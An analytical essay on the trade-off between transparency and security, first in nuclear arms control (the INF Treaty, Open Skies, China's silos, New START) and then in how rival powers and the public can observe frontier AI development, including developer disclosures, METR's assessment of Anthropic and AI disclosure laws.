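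Suspicion remained even with the sensor, and Soviet officials later complained that its images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the treaty allowed. But the sensor came close to what the model describes, since it gave inspectors the fact they needed and little else. The treaty also limited the risk by restricting inspections to a set period.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much they had to hide. In August 1986 Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, warned the Politburo that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose their weakness and disorder, and that foreigners would "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him, having concluded that the armed forces mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing inspections more intrusive than the Americans wanted, although some of this may have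 been bluff.

The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on a government's view of what it must keep secret, and Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, stress that this view can change. This helps explain the treaty, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a scholar judges the trade-off mild because two states reached a deal, nothing can disprove the theory. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using memoirs and internal papers from before the treaty.

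### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so they compare technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. When distinguishability is low, an arms control agreement needs closer monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see other secrets too, including commercial ones.

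They examined 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Deals with few or restricted inspections. Warships, aircraft, tanks (16 cases) |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Deals with close inspection of a narrow activity. Nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | Worst prospects. Cyber weapons, drones, later space technology (5 cases) |

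Nuclear technology shows that a state can accept close inspection of a technology with few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so satellites alone cannot verify its purpose. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal commercial nuclear secrets, but not that they would learn about West Germany's armed forces. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

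As space technology advanced, it became harder to tell whether a spacecraft was a weapon. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington insisted was civilian but could not easily prove harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

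Vaynman and Volpe expect technologies of this kind to include military AI, and they suggest limiting what states do with them instead of what states own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to see than their production. But other states can detect a violation only after it has done harm.

The table fits the history well, but it is a weaker test than the number of cases suggests. Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and only two cases fall in the category with the best prospects. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their pessimism about biotechnology, because states signed it without any means of verification. That is reasonable, since the Soviet Union went on to violate it, but it means that both a failed negotiation and a signed treaty can confirm the same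 prediction. Governments also have some control over distinguishability, as when Soviet planners made their missiles easier to recognise by putting them in silos.

### Domestic politics and the wish for superiority

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. This figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused or how much safe inspections would have saved. It includes weapons that nobody tried to limit and forces that the rivals would have kept under any agreement. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety rather than at random, and they claim only that the trade-off is probably common enough to explain a substantial part of arms control failures.

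Many earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control, because hawks in the United States demanded more monitoring than Moscow would accept, while doves were content with less. Coe and Vaynman reply that if monitoring were harmless, both governments could have accepted whatever level the most suspicious hawks wanted.

This reply assumes that the hawks meant what they said. Coe and Vaynman give some reason to doubt that, because they report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. The press reports they cite on the American quarrel over INF inspections date from 1987, when a treaty was close. Many American officials seem to have considered the risk to their own secrets seriously only when the Soviet Union might agree. Before then, they could demand inspections to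 avoid a deal without openly rejecting one.

Domestic politics can also make agreement easier. In her book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state can help because it makes the rival's future behaviour harder to predict. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement, but if new leaders or political trouble there make it less sure, it may risk a deal with strict monitoring. In 1987 American officials were unsure what to make of Gorbachev, and Soviet advisers were studying how the Iran–Contra scandal and the loss of the Senate had weakened Reagan. This account explains the timing of the INF Treaty better than the sensor does, though the sensor helps explain how the two sides could agree on the details.

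Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants to be stronger than its rivals should prefer to achieve this cheaply through an agreement, so wanting superiority is not enough to explain why states refuse limits. The Washington treaty supports their argument, since it kept the American fleet larger than the Japanese one and saved both countries money. But such a deal requires the weaker side to accept staying weaker. The Soviet Union would not accept this in 1964, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. A state that expects to catch up soon may think any limit it could get today is worse than waiting.

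Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are open to a deal. It took the Cuban missile crisis to convince Cold War leaders of the danger of nuclear war, and nothing comparable has happened since. Governments also fear that a rival will ask for political concessions if they seem too eager to negotiate. A Russian official who wanted arms control talks, for example, would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to withhold them as leverage over Ukraine.

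## Whether more transparency makes rivals safer

Governments usually discuss inspections as a condition of an agreement to limit weapons. But a government can also offer openness without limiting weapons, hoping that a rival that sees no attack coming will stop fearing one. President Eisenhower made the best-known offer of this kind at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would also let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures away to study. The proposal became known as Open Skies.

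Khrushchev gave his answer at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, called it "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information the two intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that was in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

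Photographs that reassure a country that no attack is coming can also help it choose targets for an attack of its own. Khrushchev complained of spying and did not mention targets, but a later analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council infers that he may have had them in mind. The Soviet Union could do far less damage to the United States than its propaganda implied, and its leaders might reasonably have feared an attack if Washington found out. American motives were mixed. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, thinks Eisenhower wanted both sides to gain, while Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the United States to learn more than it gave away.

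In August 1956 Eisenhower was still urging the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, to accept the idea. By then U-2 spy planes had begun to photograph Soviet bases without permission.

### The case for openness

The argument for openness is that better information prevents inflated estimates, failed bargains and false alarms. Photographs from the CORONA satellites, for example, helped end the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

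Statistical evidence partly supports the argument. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 and found that military disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they report that states with satellites were also less likely to be attacked, even after allowing for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

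They think satellites differ from other kinds of spying because they work even when everyone knows about them. A government that discovers a spy or a tapped computer can shut off the leak, but it can't easily hide an army from a satellite. A country planning a surprise attack like Japan's on Pearl Harbor therefore knows that its preparations will probably be seen.

However, states did not acquire satellites at random. Before 2010, most owners were rich powers with nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Pairs in which both states had satellites included the United States and the Soviet Union, which had other strong reasons to avoid war. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it. A statistically significant effect may also be small in absolute terms. If one pair of states in 2,000 had a serious dispute in a given year, halving the rate would prevent one dispute a year for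 every 4,000 pairs.

Early and Gartzke argue that satellites also help attackers, but that this advantage usually leads to concessions instead of war because everyone knows about it. If so, some disputes never happened because a weaker state gave way, which avoided a war but would hardly have made that state feel safer.

As Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Gartzke and Early wrote that exposing military preparations had led a growing share of aggressors to scale down or reconsider their plans, though they conceded that exposure was not always enough. Commercial satellites photographed the troops and Washington published its own warnings, but Russia invaded in February 2022. Exposure deters an attacker that needs surprise, and Russian leaders evidently thought they could win without much of it.

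Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied what happens when states hide their strength. They measured hidden strength using secret alliances, because historians can now read treaties that rivals could not see at the time. This partly answers Gartzke's objection that scholars cannot observe private information. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, their 2016 study found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects. It also concluded that mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict, contrary to Fey and Ramsay's argument.

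But states also choose when to make secret alliances, and sometimes they make them because they already plan to fight. Prussia signed one with Italy in April 1866 because it was preparing for war with Austria, which began in June. The study is therefore better evidence that hidden strength and conflict are correlated than of how many wars disclosure would have prevented.

### What happened when institutions shared information

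Case studies can show whether information changed anybody's mind. Lindley traced events in five crises handled by the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power meetings that began in 1814, and in four United Nations peacekeeping missions. He found that transparency was moderately helpful in several cases and rarely harmful.

Transparency sometimes helped by deterring a rival rather than calming its fears. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France made a secret alliance against Russian and Prussian claims in Poland and Saxony. By Lindley's account, the British foreign secretary revealed it to the tsar the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. Many histories, however, say that the tsar saw the text only that spring, when Napoleon sent him a copy. If Lindley is right, the alliance helped keep the peace because Russia learned of it quickly.

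The peacekeeping missions had less success where the two sides already knew a lot about each other or distrusted each other deeply. On the Golan Heights, inspectors could add little to what Israeli and Syrian intelligence already knew. In Cyprus, each side was often so suspicious of building work along the buffer zone that no report could reassure it. In Cambodia, by contrast, some voters feared that the pencils in polling stations contained radio beacons. UN broadcasts helped to dispel such rumours, and turnout reached 90 per cent. Lindley concludes that transparency calms fears only in a "Goldilocks zone", where the fears are mistaken but still weak enough for new facts to correct.

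Great-power rivals may often fall outside this zone because they have large intelligence services and long-standing suspicions. Peacekeepers also usually arrive after a ceasefire, so the missions provide little evidence about states that are preparing to fight.

The closest test of Eisenhower's idea involved two smaller states, Hungary and Romania. In March 1990 ethnic Romanians and Hungarians fought in the Transylvanian town of Tirgu Mures. A year later the two countries agreed that each could fly over the other four times a year, for up to eight hours at a time. A Hungarian negotiator called the effects "enormous". Lindley accepts that the flights helped persuade the public and foreign observers that relations were stable, but suspects that the two countries gained as much from the appearance of transparency as from any new information.

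### How opacity can protect a weaker side

The main argument against openness is that a state may depend on secrecy to protect its forces from attack. Suppose a stronger rival fires two warheads at each of the state's mobile missiles that it can find. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, a missile the rival has found has only a 1% chance of surviving.

| Weaker side's force | Rival finds 30% | Rival finds all |
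|---|---|---|
| **20 missiles** | About 14 survive | 82% chance that none survives |
| **300 missiles** | About 211 survive | About 3 survive; 5% chance that none does |

The example uses invented numbers and assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. The state with 20 missiles depends almost entirely on secrecy to protect them. The state with 300 is less exposed, partly because attacking all of them would take 600 warheads.

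Better sensing can make a crisis less stable by frightening the weaker side as well as tempting the stronger one. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may scatter them, let local commanders decide when to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack. Each step makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, criticises campaigners who assume that openness always brings security, and warns that openness could set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely.

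Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is increasing this danger whether or not governments choose to be open. Counterforce means attacking a rival's weapons instead of its cities. States have traditionally protected their missiles by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them. Lieber and Press think accurate warheads have made silos less protective, and that radar satellites, drones and fast data processing are making missiles harder to hide. They conclude that cutting arsenals has become riskier, since a smaller force is easier to destroy.

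Critics reply that no leader could be sure of finding every missile at once. Tunnels, decoys and frequent movement make a perfect attack very unlikely, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. That is a good reason to doubt that a government would attack in calm times. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who expects war anyway may prefer to strike first and face three missiles instead of 300.

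The Berlin crisis of 1961 offers some evidence for both sides. By September American intelligence knew how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. That month Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a limited bomber attack meant to destroy Soviet long-range nuclear forces on the ground. The plan depended on those forces being few and vulnerable. The fear that the Russian analysis attributes to Soviet leaders in 1955 therefore had some basis. But Kennedy did not order the attack, and his advisers could not promise him that no Soviet weapon would get through.

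Soviet opacity also had a price, since it fed the American fears of a bomber gap and a missile gap.

### China's silo fields

China has relied on opacity for longer than any other large nuclear power. It publishes no figures for its warheads or missiles. Chinese officials say openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They add that the United States and Russia, with much larger arsenals, should disarm first. Chinese scholars also argue that a small force is safer if a rival doesn't know its size or location.

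That argument was strong when China had only about 20 missiles that could reach all of the United States. But secrecy also encouraged wild estimates. In 2011 a Georgetown University project led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's network of missile tunnels and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 warheads. Most specialists rejected the figure and thought the true number was in the low hundreds.

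In the summer of 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three large fields of missile silos under construction in China. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute identified about 120 silos near Yumen, in Gansu province. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, and Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's Air University found a third in Inner Mongolia. Together the fields have about 320 silos.

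Washington took the fields as evidence of a major change in Chinese strategy. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, called the expansion "breathtaking" and spoke of a "strategic breakout". His command remarked that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The American government therefore probably learned little from the pictures, but Congress and American allies could now see the evidence for themselves. In 2023 a congressional commission on nuclear strategy recommended preparing to deter China and Russia at the same time.

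Satellites could count the silos but not the missiles inside them. Some analysts suggested that China might move a small number of missiles between many silos, so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. Its estimates of the whole arsenal have changed too:

| Pentagon report | Chinese warheads | Forecast |
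|---|---|---|
| **2020** | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| **2021** | No new count | Up to 700 by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| **2024** | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| **2025** | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an independent group that tracks arsenals, put the number at about 600 in January 2025.

Lieber and Press would expect this build-up from a state that no longer trusts concealment. If American sensors can find a small force, a larger one restores some of the lost safety. But a government that wanted to match the United States, or keep it out of a war over Taiwan, might also build these silos, and photographs cannot show which motive matters most. Beijing has said that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but not how large that minimum is, so American planners have had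 to make their own estimate.

### The end of New START

The United States and Russia exchanged nuclear information more thoroughly than any other two rivals. Their New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. They exchanged data twice a year on their forces, including the forces' locations. They notified each other when they moved or converted weapons, and each could make 18 inspections a year.

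The exchange of information under New START broke down in stages. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's strategic forces in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and the United States then withheld its own data and notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and inspections have not resumed.

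The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but they can no longer check how many warheads each missile carries. Inspectors used to choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. If a tenth of a rival's missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and thirty checks would have a 96% chance. Without inspections, a planner facing 300 missiles that can each carry one to four warheads must allow for anything from 300 to 1,200 warheads.

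Because the United States had lost its checks on Russian missiles, the State Department could say only, in its January 2025 compliance report, that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and might at times have slightly exceeded it. Russia has lost the same checks on American missiles, which is a serious matter for its planners because the United States could put many stored warheads back on those missiles.

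The two countries also have permanent communication centres for exchanging notices about nuclear forces. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, in *Truth or Dare*, found no evidence that either side had used the centres to clarify its nuclear signals after the invasion of Ukraine.

### What to reveal, and to whom

The effect of openness depends heavily on what it reveals. When President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in 1989, negotiators argued over how much detail the flights should capture. According to *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), NATO wanted cameras that could pick out objects 15 centimetres across, while the Soviet side wanted a limit of 30. The treaty settled on 30, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry. It came into force in 2002 and required 72 hours' notice of a flight. An American official told Lindley that a state could hide a secret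 device in that time, but not a mobilising army.

The negotiators also disagreed about who should see the pictures. The Soviet Union wanted all members to share them, while the United States objected that this would encourage better camouflage. In the end every member could obtain them, which mattered most to countries without satellites. Apart from the Hungarian and Romanian cases, Lindley found it very hard to document any in which the flights had changed a government's view of a threat.

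In May 2020 the United States announced it would leave the treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using the pictures to help target critical infrastructure with precision weapons (The Washington Times, 2020). A Russian deputy foreign minister called the withdrawal a blow to European security (The Moscow Times, *Russia Calls U.S. Leaving Open Skies Treaty a 'Blow' to European Security*, 2020). Russia left the following year. The two governments had almost swapped the positions they took in Geneva. A picture of an empty railway yard near a border can reassure a neighbour that fears invasion, but a picture of a power station gives little reassurance and may help someone plan a strike.

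Openness is also safer when the forces it reveals could survive an attack. The United States and Russia could tell each other where their silos were because each also had missiles on submarines at sea, whose positions New START did not require them to disclose. China's submarines are fewer and probably easier to find, so it would risk more by revealing where its land-based missiles are. Disclosing only the size of its arsenal would be less risky. Oliker and colleagues suggest that China, Britain and France begin by publishing only totals for deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers, though they expect China to refuse. When China had 20 long-range missiles, even the total could have helped an attacker judge whether it had found them all. That risk is much smaller now that China has about 600 warheads, and American planners have more reason to prepare for the 1,000 or more they expect.

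## What the United States, China and Europe can see of each other's AI

Analysts can count China's missile silos in satellite images, but an AI model is a file that fits on a few disks, and its developer can keep its existence secret. Outsiders learn about a model mainly from what its developer publishes and what the law requires the developer to disclose. Chinese developers tend to publish the models themselves, while American developers tend to publish reports about them. Europe has strong legal rights to information but makes few of the most capable models.

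### Released models

Anyone with an account can test the models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell over the internet. The tester sees the model's answers but not its weights, and the developer can see who is asking and cut them off. Publishing the weights removes both limits. American researchers can download a model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, run it on their own computers, and retrain it to find out what it does without its safeguards. They can do this without DeepSeek knowing. China is the most exposed of the three powers because its leading labs publish their weights, while the leading American labs mostly don't.

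Tests of released models are fairly reliable, but they establish only the minimum a model can do, because users often discover new abilities later by giving it better instructions or tools. A model's weights do not include its training data, and Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that even someone who has the weights may be unable to explain a particular answer. The developer also decides which version to release, and when.

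### Internal models

Developers usually finish a model months before they release it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, reported that OpenAI would keep this second model internal for months. They expected the gap between internal and public models to widen, because a company whose model can do research gains by keeping it from competitors.

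In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). On 4 December OpenAI published papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Outsiders know about these abilities because OpenAI published the proofs, but a developer that used a similar model to break codes would have no reason to publish anything.

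In November OpenAI also published a record of its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, averaged over $N$ pieces. A lower figure means better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

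Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. They work at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. At the old rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years. At the new rate it would take less than five months, if the rate lasts. A foreign planner who knew only the old trend could have overestimated that time by more than two years.

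In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which announced OpenAI's perplexity figures, Pachocki (2026) concedes that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He considers shared safety measures across the industry more urgent, and wants perplexity to become a common yardstick. It is not one yet, because OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code. A Chinese lab can see how fast OpenAI is moving but cannot score its own models on the same text. OpenAI also disclosed its results without its methods, much as the Pentagon did when it announced stealth aircraft in 1980.

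The United States reveals the most at this layer, mainly because its companies volunteer results. The evidence is therefore patchy and probably flattering.

### Chips and data centres

Satellite pictures of a data centre do not show which chips are inside or how busy they are. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's compute, despite considerable research.

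An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so the site can run 50,000 chips. They could be old chips that do one unit of work or new ones that do three, and they could be running anywhere from 30% to 90% of the time. Even an analyst who knows the exact power supply could then only place the site's output between 15,000 and 135,000 units, a ninefold range.

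The range is narrower for American sites because chipmakers and cloud companies report sales and spending to their shareholders, and local authorities publish planning documents. This makes the United States the easiest of the three powers to observe. Washington knows something about the foreign chips that China buys legally, because it licenses many of the sales, but it knows much less about smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones.

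Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The British Admiralty had a similar problem in 1909, when it tried to work out Germany's battleship programme from the size of its shipyards.

### Training methods

Chinese labs often publish papers explaining how they trained their models, while the leading American labs now describe their methods only in outline. This makes China the most exposed power at this layer too. The Chinese papers are useful because other researchers can try the methods, but they leave out information such as failed experiments and the sources of the data.

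American methods also leak when researchers change jobs or information is stolen. Delaney and Acharya describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. They also cite a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, whose highest level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two.

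Theft creates a more one-sided gap in knowledge than publication does. The thief learns the method, others do not, and the owner may not notice, just as Japan did not notice in 1921 that the United States was reading its cables.

### Military use

All three powers hide most of what their armed forces and intelligence services do with AI. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that AI companies also keep quiet because they don't want to publicise failures or upset a government customer. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 papers for work on evaluating AI in foreign policy and found 12.

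Military AI is easiest to observe in the United States, because Congress debates the military budget and the Pentagon announces many contracts. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such notices identify the suppliers but reveal very little about what officers use the models for. Chinese military units publish some purchasing notices, which have the same limitation. The EU's AI Act does not make European military AI easier to observe, because it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

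### Government intentions

Governments publish a great deal about their AI policies, but outsiders still struggle to predict what they will do. In July 2026 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the first remark as settled policy, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If he is right, outsiders could not learn the answer even by spying.

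Informed observers can read the same evidence very differently. Four members of ChinaTalk's team gave estimates of 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent for the chance that Beijing would restrict a Chinese equivalent of Mythos to the state and the lab that built it. Mythos is Anthropic's most powerful line of models, known for finding security flaws in software.

American intentions are easier to follow, thanks to Congress, the courts and frequent leaks, though they can change quickly. The European Union's are the easiest to follow, because it negotiates its AI laws largely in public and cannot change them without another long negotiation.

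| Layer | What outsiders can see, and how | Reliability | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Released models** | Abilities, through tests; weights, where the developer publishes them | Good, but only a minimum | China |
| **Internal models** | Published results, outside assessments, leaks | Poor | United States |
| **Chips and data centres** | Buildings and power supply, by satellite; company accounts; trade records | Fair for buildings, poor for what the chips do | United States |
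| **Training methods** | Papers, staff who change jobs, theft | Good where labs publish, otherwise poor | China |
| **Military use** | Budgets, contracts, purchasing notices | Poor | United States |
| **Government intentions** | Laws, speeches, leaks | Fair for written rules, poor for future decisions | European Union |

### Why Chinese labs publish models and American labs publish safety reports

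A company that is behind has more to gain from openness. By releasing their weights for free, Chinese labs have won users around the world who wanted a cheaper alternative to American models. Competitors who are ahead also have less to learn from these labs' papers. The leading American labs depend largely on selling access to their models. Publishing the weights would undercut that business, and publishing their methods would help others catch up.

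American labs publish safety reports because customers and governments want reassurance and, since January 2026, because California requires them. A safety report can describe how well a model helps with a cyberattack without explaining how the model was trained, so readers learn a good deal about the dangers of American models but fairly little about how they were made. Chinese labs often disclose more about how they made their models than about the dangers.

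Unlike the labs, the Chinese state has a history of secrecy. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang cites the country's nuclear and satellite programme, which was highly secret in its early years, and the cities that Mao's government built in remote regions to hide defence industries. She thinks a frontier model would be easier to hide than a factory, since so many companies are training models at once. Hiding the researchers would be harder, because China has a small circle of star researchers, many of whom have worked abroad, and their colleagues might notice if several of them disappeared into a government project.

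A country can learn something when a rival's scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. American analysts could notice a similar silence from Chinese AI labs, but the reason for it would be unclear, because a lab may also stop publishing to make money. ChinaTalk reports that some have already begun to do so.

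If Chinese labs are open partly because they are behind, they will probably publish less as they catch up. The United States would then lose its best source on Chinese AI just as the race became close.

### Whether Beijing has limited open releases

Beijing has not stopped Chinese labs from publishing weights, but it has started to build the means to do so. In July 2026 officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models at meetings that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The officials also considered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. That month the Chinese lab Moonshot still released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, apparently without close official scrutiny.

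In October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. Days later an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to publish their models and license them abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reported that the account also said AI companies could keep selling "as usual". The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, concludes that Beijing is not stopping these exports but is making clear that it can.

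According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the proposed rules would cover the transfer of a model or its installation on servers abroad, but not its use through a website, an app or a programming interface. The distinction makes commercial sense, since Chinese companies could go on selling their services. But outsiders could no longer examine a model in private. They would have to send their test questions to a Chinese company, which could read them, change the model between tests or refuse to answer.

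### What Anthropic let METR see

Companies sometimes give an outsider information they withhold from the public. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and documents so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

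Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence was confidential and could have helped its competitors move faster, so it faced a version of the transparency–security trade-off.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether a conclusion depended on it, so the public knows roughly where information is missing. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, though. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what it showed.

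The assessment also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company wrote in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

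The public statement was accurate, but an outsider could have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3 times. At that speed, what used to be a year's progress takes about nine months, and at 1.97 times it takes about six. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

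On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR, a private organisation in California, had seen evidence that was unavailable to the legislature of a close American ally.

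### What the law makes developers disclose

Several governments now require developers to disclose some information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the most disclosure about internal models. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a report on each new frontier model and a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

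Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish under SB 53. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries about internal models through a records request.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to companies of the same size. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

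The EU's AI Act gives officials more information than it gives the public. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and provide it on request to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. They must publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand further documents and can test such a model itself.

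A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, but they only have to publish summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused.

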